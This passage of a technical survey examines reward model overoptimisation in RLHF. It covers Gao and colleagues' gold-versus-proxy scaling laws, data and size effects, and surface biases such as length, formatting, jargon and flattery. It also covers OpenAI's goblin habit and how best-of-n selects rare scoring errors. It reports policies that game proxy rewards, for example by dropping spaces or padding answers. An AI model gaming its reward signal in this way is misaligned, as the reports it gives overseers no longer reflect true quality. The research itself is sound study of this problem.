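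However, the rare bad response also scores far higher than the common one, although they are equally bad. Early stopping keeps a rarely compared response near its starting score, so a bad one does not get a low score. If nonsense almost never appears in the comparisons, a brief training run could leave it with a higher score than ordinary bad answers that have lost many times.

Zhu and colleagues proposed adjusting the labels as well as the reward model's weights. After each training pass, their method replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the probability the model now predicts. When comparisons are scarce, a label drifts towards one half before the scores have moved much, so an isolated result loses its influence. The scores move first when comparisons are plentiful, and the labels then follow them.

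They tested the method on public comparisons of assistant answers, relabelled with random noise by a 6-billion-parameter reward model treated as the ground truth. The held-out loss kept falling where ordinary training had begun to overfit. A policy trained on the resulting scores continued to improve, whereas one trained on scores from ordinary training got worse after a few thousand steps. The method still requires some care about when to stop, because their analysis shows that for any one pair it converges only when the label is one half and both scores are equal. In the experiments, they restored the best checkpoint after every pass.

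### Measuring the rise and fall of quality

Overfitting explains why scores contain errors, but not how much those errors damage a policy. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this damage carefully. They needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality.

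The researchers generated 100,000 pairs of responses and always marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and used the other 90,000 to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with reinforcement learning. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

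Two formulas fitted the gold reward well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and let R be the gain in gold reward. Then

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and this β is not the penalty strength, which is also written β. Roughly, α measures how much true quality rises in the first steps of optimisation, and β measures how fast that gain shrinks. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near d = 0, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

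Setting the derivative to zero gives the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. For best-of-n,

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β),

and the gain at that point is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning,

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1),

and the gain there is β·exp(α/β − 1). The whole gain has gone when d reaches twice its best value under best-of-n, or e times its best value under reinforcement learning. In terms of KL divergence, that is 4 times and about 7.4 times the best amount.

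The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the gold reward followed the formula's prediction.

Larger proxies did better, and the improvement followed a regular pattern. For best-of-n, both constants changed roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size and only β fell. Because β appears in an exponent, a modest fall has a large effect on the peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak comes at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to about 20 nats and raises the gain to 1.79.

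A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. When the researchers replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the gold reward started higher and rose less, but it peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. In this experiment, the size of the reward model affected overoptimisation much more than the size of the policy did.

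### Why random errors are not enough

It is tempting to blame the fall in quality on noise in the scores. Gao and colleagues show that simple noise can't produce it. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, both follow a normal distribution, and both average zero. If a response has proxy score c, its expected true quality is

c · V_quality / (V_quality + V_noise),

where V stands for variance. When the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is real. When noise is nine times as large, a tenth of it is. The expected quality never falls as the score rises, however noisy the proxy.

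Under these assumptions, even a useless reward model would be fairly harmless in best-of-n. If its scores were unrelated to quality, the selected response would be an ordinary sample from the policy. A reward model would select worse-than-average responses only if its errors systematically favoured bad text. The researchers take the fall in β as a sign that larger proxies are less prone to such errors on unfamiliar responses.

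In one of their examples, a lack of information does not fully explain a small proxy's errors. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold reward of 0.48. Its top choice out of 100 responses, and also out of 1,000, was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole that damages passing vehicles. That answer's gold reward of 0.55 was slightly higher than the sponge's, so the gold model is an imperfect judge too. None of these answers is gibberish, since best-of-n can only choose among responses the original policy writes, but the tornado answer does not solve the riddle.

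### When there is too little to learn from

Gao and colleagues also found that their proxy reward models worked poorly when the models or their training datasets were too small. Their analysis excluded two models with fewer than 3 million parameters, whose accuracy was close to chance and did not fit the trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and optimising against them gained little.

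In this experiment, larger networks learned faster than smaller ones above the threshold, but they needed about as many comparisons to reach it, even though they bring more knowledge from pretraining. The researchers warn that the finding about the threshold contradicts other results inside OpenAI and could be peculiar to their set-up.

Perhaps 2,000 comparisons simply provide too few training steps. To check, the researchers went through 2,000 comparisons four times and compared the outcome with one pass over 8,000, which takes the same number of steps:

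| Training data | Validation loss | Improvement on chance (0.693) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The three extra passes lowered the loss by 0.002 and did not change the gold reward after optimisation. The 6,000 extra comparisons lowered the loss by 0.031, about 14 times as much, and raised the gold reward substantially.

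Four passes over the data did no damage here, unlike with InstructGPT. This is probably because the gold model's labels were always consistent, so there were no wrong labels to memorise. The comparison therefore shows that repeating data is a poor substitute for adding new data, but it gives little evidence of how much harm repetition does when people supply the labels.

Neither threshold explains the result with Branwen's folk tunes. The small GPT-2 had about 40 times as many parameters as the smallest proxy that worked, and 7,429 ratings are well above 2,000. But the thresholds come from clean labels on pairs that share a prompt, and the threshold for one listener's ratings of unrelated tunes could be much higher.

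### From two prompts to a thousand

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias propose one, the square-root rule mentioned earlier, which they derive from a simplified model of the problem.

In the model, the true reward of every possible response is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. A policy learns about rewards only through M comparisons, and it may move at most K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about rewards. The expected gain then satisfies

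gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about any others, so it can at best find the highest reward among those, and the highest of N normal draws lies at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The limit from K follows from a standard inequality, by which the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

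A team could nearly reach the bound by choosing about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. Picking the best relevant response from that ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when M and K are large. In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one cannot increase the gain but may do harm.

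This model leaves out extrapolation error, the failure that matters most for nonsense. In it, a response that nobody compared has average expected quality, and an ideal scoring rule treats it as average. Real reward models extrapolate from the responses in their training data to new ones, sometimes very badly. The theorem limits how much a policy can gain but not how much it can lose.

The researchers took 1,000 English prompts that people had entered on LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each prompt, and the researchers split these into 300 pairs. A 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron series labelled the pairs. The proxies were Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over the data. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000, then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses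 to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gain across ten values of M, while √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. Log M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the result for √(log M). When the researchers added random errors that reversed about a third of the labels, log M explained slightly more of the variance for this proxy than √(log M) did, 95.4% compared with 95.1%. √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies better than log M, and the difference was statistically significant for error-free labels.

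The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, a straight line in log M differs from √(log M) by at most about 4% of the total rise. The curves diverge at larger M. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons should add 74% of the earlier rise if the gain follows log M, and 59% if it follows √(log M). Returns diminish steeply in both cases, and the experiment supports that conclusion much more strongly than it supports the square root.

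The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so 600 comparisons cover only two prompts and 300,000 cover a thousand. Training a reward model on two prompts and testing it on 128 others is a severe test of generalisation, however many comparisons are used. The curve therefore shows the combined effect of more comparisons and more varied prompts. A model trained on 600 comparisons from 600 different prompts might do considerably better.

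The number of training steps also varied. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest run had one update and the largest had 500. Gao and colleagues had controlled for this with their repeated passes and found that steps mattered little, but they did not test runs as short as a single update. Separating the three influences would require runs that spread the same M over different numbers of prompts, and runs with smaller batches.

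The peak gain also overstates how useful a weak reward model would be in practice. The researchers found the best n by looking at the gold reward, which a developer does not have. Two proxies with the same peak gain could differ greatly in how fast quality falls as n increases past the peak.

### Whether size or data matters more

Comparing small and large reward models is only fair when both learn from the same data. Four sets of results meet that condition, and they agree fairly well. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that each doubling of the network's size added about 1.8 percentage points of validation accuracy, while each doubling of the data added about 1.1. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced that work with the open Pythia models and 92,858 comparisons. The T5 reward models of Eisenstein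 and colleagues are the third set. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models on up to 40 million comparisons, though most of the models used a curated set of 26 million.

| | Smallest model | Largest model | Points gained per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 65.8% (220M) | 71.4% (3B) | 1.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 62.8% (1B) | 68.9% (6.9B) | 2.2 |
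| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3 models, average of seven benchmarks | 70.9 (0.6B) | 79.3 (8B) | 2.2 |

Doubling a model's size adds about two points when the data stay the same, though the gains shrink towards the top of the range. In the Pythia series, going from 1 to 2.8 billion parameters added 4.1 points, and going from 2.8 to 6.9 billion added 2.0.

Better data can outweigh a very large difference in model size. The best earlier open reward model that Liu and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8 across seven benchmarks, while their own model with 1.7 billion averaged 75.2. The older model still scored higher on two of the benchmarks, by 95.1 to 90.3 on RewardBench and 76.5 to 68.3 on its successor. The smallest of the new models, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a lower average than the older model.

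The quality of the comparisons mattered as well as their number. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not raise the reward model's score above its starting point, while about 290,000 curated ones were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to overtake the previous best. More careful human labelling also helped. Labels raised the average score of 71.0 by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines, search engines and other tools.

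The choice of base model can matter as much as the number of comparisons or the model's size. Two reward models with about 8 billion parameters each were trained on the same 26 million comparisons. The one built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8, and the one built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3. This 6.5-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from increasing Qwen3 from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Readers therefore learn little from hearing that a reward model is "small" unless they also know its base model and training data.

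Gao and colleagues found that extra parameters did not help a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With tens of thousands, doubling the model's size improved accuracy somewhat more than doubling the data. They suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through size or data, and found weak evidence for this.

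Small reward models may have weaknesses that average accuracy doesn't show. The second version of RewardBench has a category called Focus that tests whether a reward model picks the answer that stays on topic. The new Qwen3 reward model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 79.4 in this category, against 88.5 for the one with 1.7 billion and 96.4 for the one with 8 billion. Earlier reward models with 8 billion parameters or more scored between 86.5 and 97.6. Training on tens of millions of comparisons had brought the smallest model close to much larger ones on average, but it was still noticeably worse at rejecting irrelevant answers. Reward models with 27 billion parameters and more also have failures that a search can find.

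Larger reward models can also train better policies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges that write a verdict in words instead of giving a score. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on about 21,800 pairs of stories, labelled by a 32-billion-parameter judge, then used the trained judges to train policies to write fiction. Among judges that answered without reasoning first, larger ones generally produced better policies according to the 32-billion-parameter judge, even when the trained judge was larger than the policy. Size helped less consistently among judges that reasoned before answering.

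In some of the same experiments, an intermediate checkpoint of a reasoning judge produced a better policy than a later checkpoint with higher held-out accuracy. Following the usual advice to stop training when held-out accuracy stops improving would have meant stopping too late. The judge's accuracy on human-written stories was still rising while it became less useful for judging stories written by the changing policy. This resembles overfitting, but a held-out set from the same source as the training data cannot detect it.

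Huang and colleagues provide the clearest link between a small modern reward model and degenerate text. They ran reinforcement learning with four random seeds at each of three model sizes. In two of the 1-billion-parameter runs, the policy drifted about 50 and 85 nats from its starting point. Both runs reached a higher total reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, but their summaries won less than 20% of comparisons with human-written ones when a GPT model was the judge. The researchers found that the policy had begun to leave out spaces, producing strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

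The 1-billion-parameter reward model had shown signs of trouble before any optimisation. Its accuracy of 62.8% on human choices was only a few points below that of the larger models. But on the same kind of data it agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, while the larger two agreed 73% and 77% of the time. Its accuracy was 50.8% on one batch of the validation data and 77.1% on another, higher than either of the larger models. It had evidently learned something that predicted human choices in some batches but not in others. The policy and reward model were both small in these runs, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the missing spaces. However, the policy would not have kept omitting spaces unless the reward model had scored that text well.

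## Surface patterns that stand in for quality

Comparisons record which response people preferred, but not why. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by using any feature more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones, even if it didn't influence anyone's choice. Many of these features are surface patterns, such as length, formatting or repetition, which a simple program could detect without understanding the response. A reward model that relies on them gives points to any text that has them, even if it has no other merit.

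### How a pattern gains weight

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a widely used collection. When only one of the two responses had list-style formatting, annotators had preferred that response 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could detect only the formatting would minimise its loss by adding log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, for a list. The loss is the same whether the lists persuaded the annotators or the better answers happened to contain lists.

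A reward model that could also judge quality would need the formatting less, but training does not pick up every feature at the same speed. Suppose that the better answer always wins, and that it is also the longer one in 66% of pairs. The network's internal representation encodes both features, but length more strongly: the two answers differ by 1 unit in the direction that represents quality and by 3 units in the direction that represents length. Let q be the number of points that better quality is worth and l the number that greater length is worth, both zero at the start. Averaged over all pairs, one training step with learning rate η changes them by

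Δq = η · 1² · [0.66·σ(−(q + l)) + 0.34·σ(−(q − l))],

Δl = η · 3² · [0.66·σ(−(q + l)) − 0.34·σ(−(q − l))].

The strength of the encoding is squared because a stronger signal changes the weight more and also makes the same change in weight move the score more. The first step adds 0.5η to q and 1.44η to l, although quality predicts every choice and length predicts only two-thirds of them.

With a learning rate of 0.01, l stays larger than q for roughly 120 steps. During that time the reward model gives the longer answer the higher score in every pair, so its accuracy is 66%. Once q exceeds l, accuracy jumps to 100%. The pairs in which the longer answer is worse now have the largest losses, and they push l down from its peak of about 0.5 towards 0.33, though never back to zero.

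Quality is much harder to detect in real text than in this example, and labels are often wrong, so the early period could last much longer. Stopping training after a single pass limits memorisation, but it also gives the model less time to learn the harder feature.

*A Long Way to Go* contains some evidence that real reward models behave like this. The researchers recorded each training pair's margin over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero, so the reward models learned little from most pairs. Among the rest, pairs with larger margins in the right direction more often had a longer preferred response. In the pairs that the reward models got most confidently wrong, the preferred response was overwhelmingly the shorter one. The researchers averaged the margins over every pass except the first, so this result shows which pairs were easy for the reward models but not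 the order in which the models learned them.

### Length and formatting

The same 2023 study showed how far length could dominate the whole procedure. The researchers trained reward models from Llama-7B on three datasets, then used PPO to train policies against those reward models. The WebGPT dataset contains answers to general questions, with human labels. Stack contains technical answers, with labels taken from upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, one when told to be helpful and the other when told to be unhelpful.

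| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of score gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the original policy, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
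| Wins against the original policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To measure how much of the score gain came from length, the researchers sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bin. For WebGPT, almost all of the gain disappeared. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, and the resulting policies won about as often as those trained with the reward model.

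The judges in those contests were OpenAI models, which may favour length, but that can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight responses from the original policy won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, so training on length must have changed something else too. Without the KL penalty, the policies trained on length alone did worse on both datasets, and the researchers suspect that the penalty had prevented repetitive text.

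A correlation of 0.72 between length and reward means that length mattered a great deal relative to everything else the reward model had learned. This relative importance determines which response best-of-n keeps. The correlation doesn't mean that length is worth many points, because even a tiny bonus for length would produce a perfect correlation if the reward model had learned nothing else.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured in *ODIN* how favouring longer answers affects a reward model's accuracy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,065 comparisons of assistant answers. In the test set, human raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. The model ranked 86.8% of those pairs correctly, but only 39.3% of the pairs in which the rejected answer was longer. It therefore scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of all pairs. Its overall accuracy was 70.1%, four points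 better than always choosing the longer answer.

If networks rely on easy patterns when they can't judge quality, smaller networks should rely on them more. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found this for length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used direct preference optimisation, in which the score is implicit in the policy and proportional to the logarithm of how many times more probable a response has become since training began. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and measured the share of variation in this score explained by length. Length explained much more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger two. It also explained more when the policy had to stay close to its starting point.

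The researchers hypothesise that a model with limited capacity extrapolates more strongly from simple features, which can cause errors on unfamiliar text. The result may not carry over fully to ordinary reward models, because they compute one number at the last token. The implicit score is a sum over tokens, so it can grow with length even if every token contributes the same small amount.

Results from RM-Bench, a benchmark for ordinary reward models, point the same way. RM-Bench pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and varies their style. On its Easy level the correct answer has the more elaborate style, with more detail or formatting. On Normal the styles match, and on Hard the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the scores of the reward models that Liu and colleagues built on Qwen3 with the same comparisons:

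| Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| 4 billion | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
| 8 billion | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

The smallest model is almost as accurate as the largest where style favours the correct answer, but it is 15 points behind and only a little better than chance where style favours the wrong one. A weaker grasp of content could produce some of this gap even if every model gave style the same bonus. One can roughly separate the two effects by assuming that margins follow a normal distribution with the same spread on all three levels. On this estimate, the largest model depends less on style, which shifts its margin by about 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 in the smallest. It also judges content better, as correctness shifts its margin by about 1.07 standard deviations, compared with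 0.77.

A larger reward model does not help when the training comparisons are poor. An older 27-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma 2 and trained on an earlier Skywork collection scored 88.9 on Easy and 42.1 on Hard, where the wrong answer looks better. A 9-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on the same collection scored 87.6 and 42.4, so both models did worse than chance on Hard.

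Length bias has since changed direction in some leading reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct solution (171 words) and a padded version of the correct solution (477 words). An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance at choosing between the correct and incorrect solutions when their lengths were similar, but usually scored the padded correct solution above the incorrect one. Several newer reward models sometimes scored the short incorrect solution above the padded correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

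Those newer models do not penalise length everywhere. On the varied responses in the second RewardBench, scores from Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama model still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. The longer responses in that benchmark probably contain more information, not just padding.

Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models scored a blunt wrong answer above the same answer with an expression of doubt. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. Scores also depended on where an answer appeared in a list of options. The researchers then added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward models could answer correctly. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the user's wrong answer the higher score in 43% of cases, and the 8-billion-parameter model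 did so in 24%.

### Consistency without the question

A response can also look right because its parts are consistent with each other, whatever the prompt was. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on reward models for mathematics. These models learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect rather than from comparisons, and their score estimates the probability that a solution is correct.

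The researchers removed the question, replaced it with one from another problem, changed its numbers, or cut away part of the solution. Removing the question changed scores the least. Of the cuts, leaving only the solution's final answer changed scores the most. Changing the numbers in the question also had a large effect, especially on school-level problems.

The reward models then chose the best of n solutions from these altered inputs. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks. The Qwen policy has 7 billion parameters and the Llama policy has 1 billion.

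| What the reward model reads | Qwen policy, 1.5B reward model, n = 16 | Qwen policy, 7B reward model, n = 16 | Llama policy, 8B reward model, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 |
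| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 |

For the Qwen policy, removing the question makes almost no difference, but selection gains only two or three points even with it. The Llama policy is a better test because selection gains 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it. About 70% of the gain therefore remains when the reward model scores solutions without the question.

Xu and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that reward models check whether a solution is coherent more than whether it answers the question. A worked solution usually repeats the quantities in the problem, so a reader could reconstruct much of the question from it. Selection for the Llama policy also became useless when the reward models were given the wrong question, which shows that they did respond to the question when one was present.

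The experiment also doesn't show that an irrelevant solution would outscore a relevant one, because swapping the questions made every candidate for a given problem equally irrelevant. A direct test would compare a neat, correct solution to a different problem with flawed attempts at the problem being asked.

### Repetition, web links and "I don't know"

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looked inside a reward model with about 7 billion parameters for whatever affected its scores, whereas the studies so far started from a pattern the researchers already suspected. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's internal representation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a phrase or a kind of punctuation. The study used 32,000 features for each of six layers.

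The author took the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score differences from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless replies and estimated how much each feature contributed. The author then checked the most important features by switching them off one at a time and rerunning the reward model. One feature responded to the phrase "I don't know". In the clearest example, switching it off raised the preferred reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected reply's score stayed the same because that reply did not contain the phrase.

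Another feature lowered the score when it responded to repeated text. Replies that repeated earlier text scored worse than fresh ones. When the author switched off this feature and a related one that responded to punctuation after a repetition, most of the gap disappeared for exact repeats. The effect was small for paraphrases and absent for replies with no repetition. The opposite happened with Branwen's tunes. This network was more than 50 times larger, and its training data may well have included repetitive replies that lost to others. Either difference could explain the result.

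Some patterns in this reward model led to wrong rankings. Several features penalised pieces of web addresses, and a reply with an invented link scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, though the addition gave the user no information. Adding "You're right" and an admission of a mistake raised the score even more.

A commenter on the study helped to explain these habits by counting phrases in the training comparisons. The opening characters of a web link appeared only in the rejected reply in 940 comparisons and only in the preferred reply in 199. "I don't know" appeared only in the rejected reply in 230 and only in the preferred reply in 165. A reward model that used only these counts would take off 1.55 points for a link and 0.33 for "I don't know". The measured effect for "I don't know" was 1.23 points, nearly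 four times as large, but the author selected that example because the effect was large, so a typical reply may lose much less.

The features never accounted for the whole difference between two scores, and the author tested only short prompts. The reward model was also weak by later standards. Other features that affected its scores tracked desirable qualities, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar.

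### Scores regressed on labelled attributes

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on the same Anthropic dataset, with 160,800 comparisons, changes a reward model. It compared two DeBERTa reward models from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters. One was trained on three other datasets, and the other on those three and Anthropic's.

A version of GPT-4 labelled every text for 19 attributes. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended targets, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then fitted

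score = α + Σ β_k · (1 if the text has attribute k, otherwise 0) + error,

with a separate α for each prompt. Each β_k estimates how many points attribute k adds when the other labelled attributes stay the same. Training on Anthropic's data raised the figure for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the one for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. So a surface pattern can lose weight when new comparisons supply evidence about something more important, though here it kept more than half.

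The reward model's agreement with the human choice on these comparisons rose from 57% to 74%, although on 8% of them the earlier model had been right and the later one was wrong. Many of the remaining disagreements may be due to errors in the human labels. GPT-4's labels agreed with the human choice 86% of the time where both reward models had agreed with it, but only 34% of the time where both had disagreed. GPT-4 and the reward models, which were trained separately, thus tended to reject the same human choices. However, they could also share a bias, and GPT-4's labels did not distinguish between the two replies in 73% of the pairs.

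A regression can't show that an attribute caused a score, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite 1% of the comparisons in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five attributes they tracked, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred reply became less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose modestly, by about an eighth.

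### Goblins in ChatGPT

Large commercial systems can also pick up a pattern that nobody intended to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, staff had noticed that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as other settings.

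To find the cause, staff compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with these words. The signal was meant to reward playful language, which often included creature words.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the personality. One likely reason is that model outputs were reused as examples for later training. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit.

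OpenAI does not say whether the signal came from a model trained on comparisons or from a language model following written criteria. It also does not say how large the bonus was, but a small one would have been enough, since reinforcement learning multiplies the effect of small differences in score. The sentences that mentioned goblins were otherwise fluent and relevant, which helps explain why the habit spread through several model generations before anyone found the cause.

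### When raters like the pattern too

Raters often like long answers and lists, so a reward model that scores these highly may be predicting their preferences correctly. A pattern can score well for three reasons. Raters may like the pattern itself, in which case any bias is in the labels. The pattern may accompany something else they like, such as extra information. Or the network may give the pattern more weight than the labels support, which is an error in learning.

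Pairs of answers that differ only in one surface pattern can show whether raters like that pattern for its own sake. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs for five patterns: length, structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one pattern, then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so any traces the model left would be in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per pattern, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection.

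Both the reward models and the human raters usually preferred the structured answer, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Across all five patterns, the average correlation between an answer having the pattern and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model trained on the Skywork data.

Jargon can mislead a reward model even when the raters have done nothing wrong. In the Skywork comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators preferred it 54.4% of the time. A separate group of raters tended to reject the answer with jargon when jargon was the only difference. The original annotators probably preferred something that came with the jargon, such as expertise, but the two groups may simply have had different tastes.

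It is harder to tell whether the network also exaggerated the patterns in the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare how often people and reward models favour a pattern, but a reward model always gives one answer the higher score, even if it predicts only a slight preference. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. A reward model that had learned only this would give longer answers a bonus of 0.23 points and correctly predict that they win 55.7% of comparisons. It would still rank the longer answer first every time, so best-of-n would always keep the longest response. In reinforcement learning with a penalty strength of 0.04, the value in *A Long Way to Go*, the same bonus would multiply a longer answer's relative probability by about 300. A weak preference that the reward model has learned faithfully can therefore do as much damage as a learning error. Telling them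 apart requires comparing the model's predicted probabilities with how often people choose the longer answer.

*A Long Way to Go* gives further evidence by retraining reward models on balanced comparisons. It removed pairs until the longer response won exactly as often as the shorter one at every length difference. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, so a slight imbalance in the labels had caused most of the bias. Accuracy on WebGPT also fell to 52.6%, which suggests that the reward model had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%, but the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. That reward model must have been using length for some other reason, or a feature that usually accompanies it.

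## How selection and search find high-scoring nonsense

A bonus for length or formatting is a small error that affects many responses. Reward models also make large errors on rare responses. These errors hardly show up in a test on a random sample, but picking the highest-scoring response selects for them.

Suppose a reward model ranks a policy's responses perfectly, except that it places the worst 1% above all the others. It still orders 98% of random pairs correctly, since it goes wrong only when one response comes from the worst 1% and the other does not. The table shows what best-of-n sampling then does, with quality given as a true percentile among the policy's ordinary responses:

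| n | Chance of choosing one of the worst 1% | Average quality of the choice | Average quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10% | 82 | 91 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 | 99 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1 | 99.9 |

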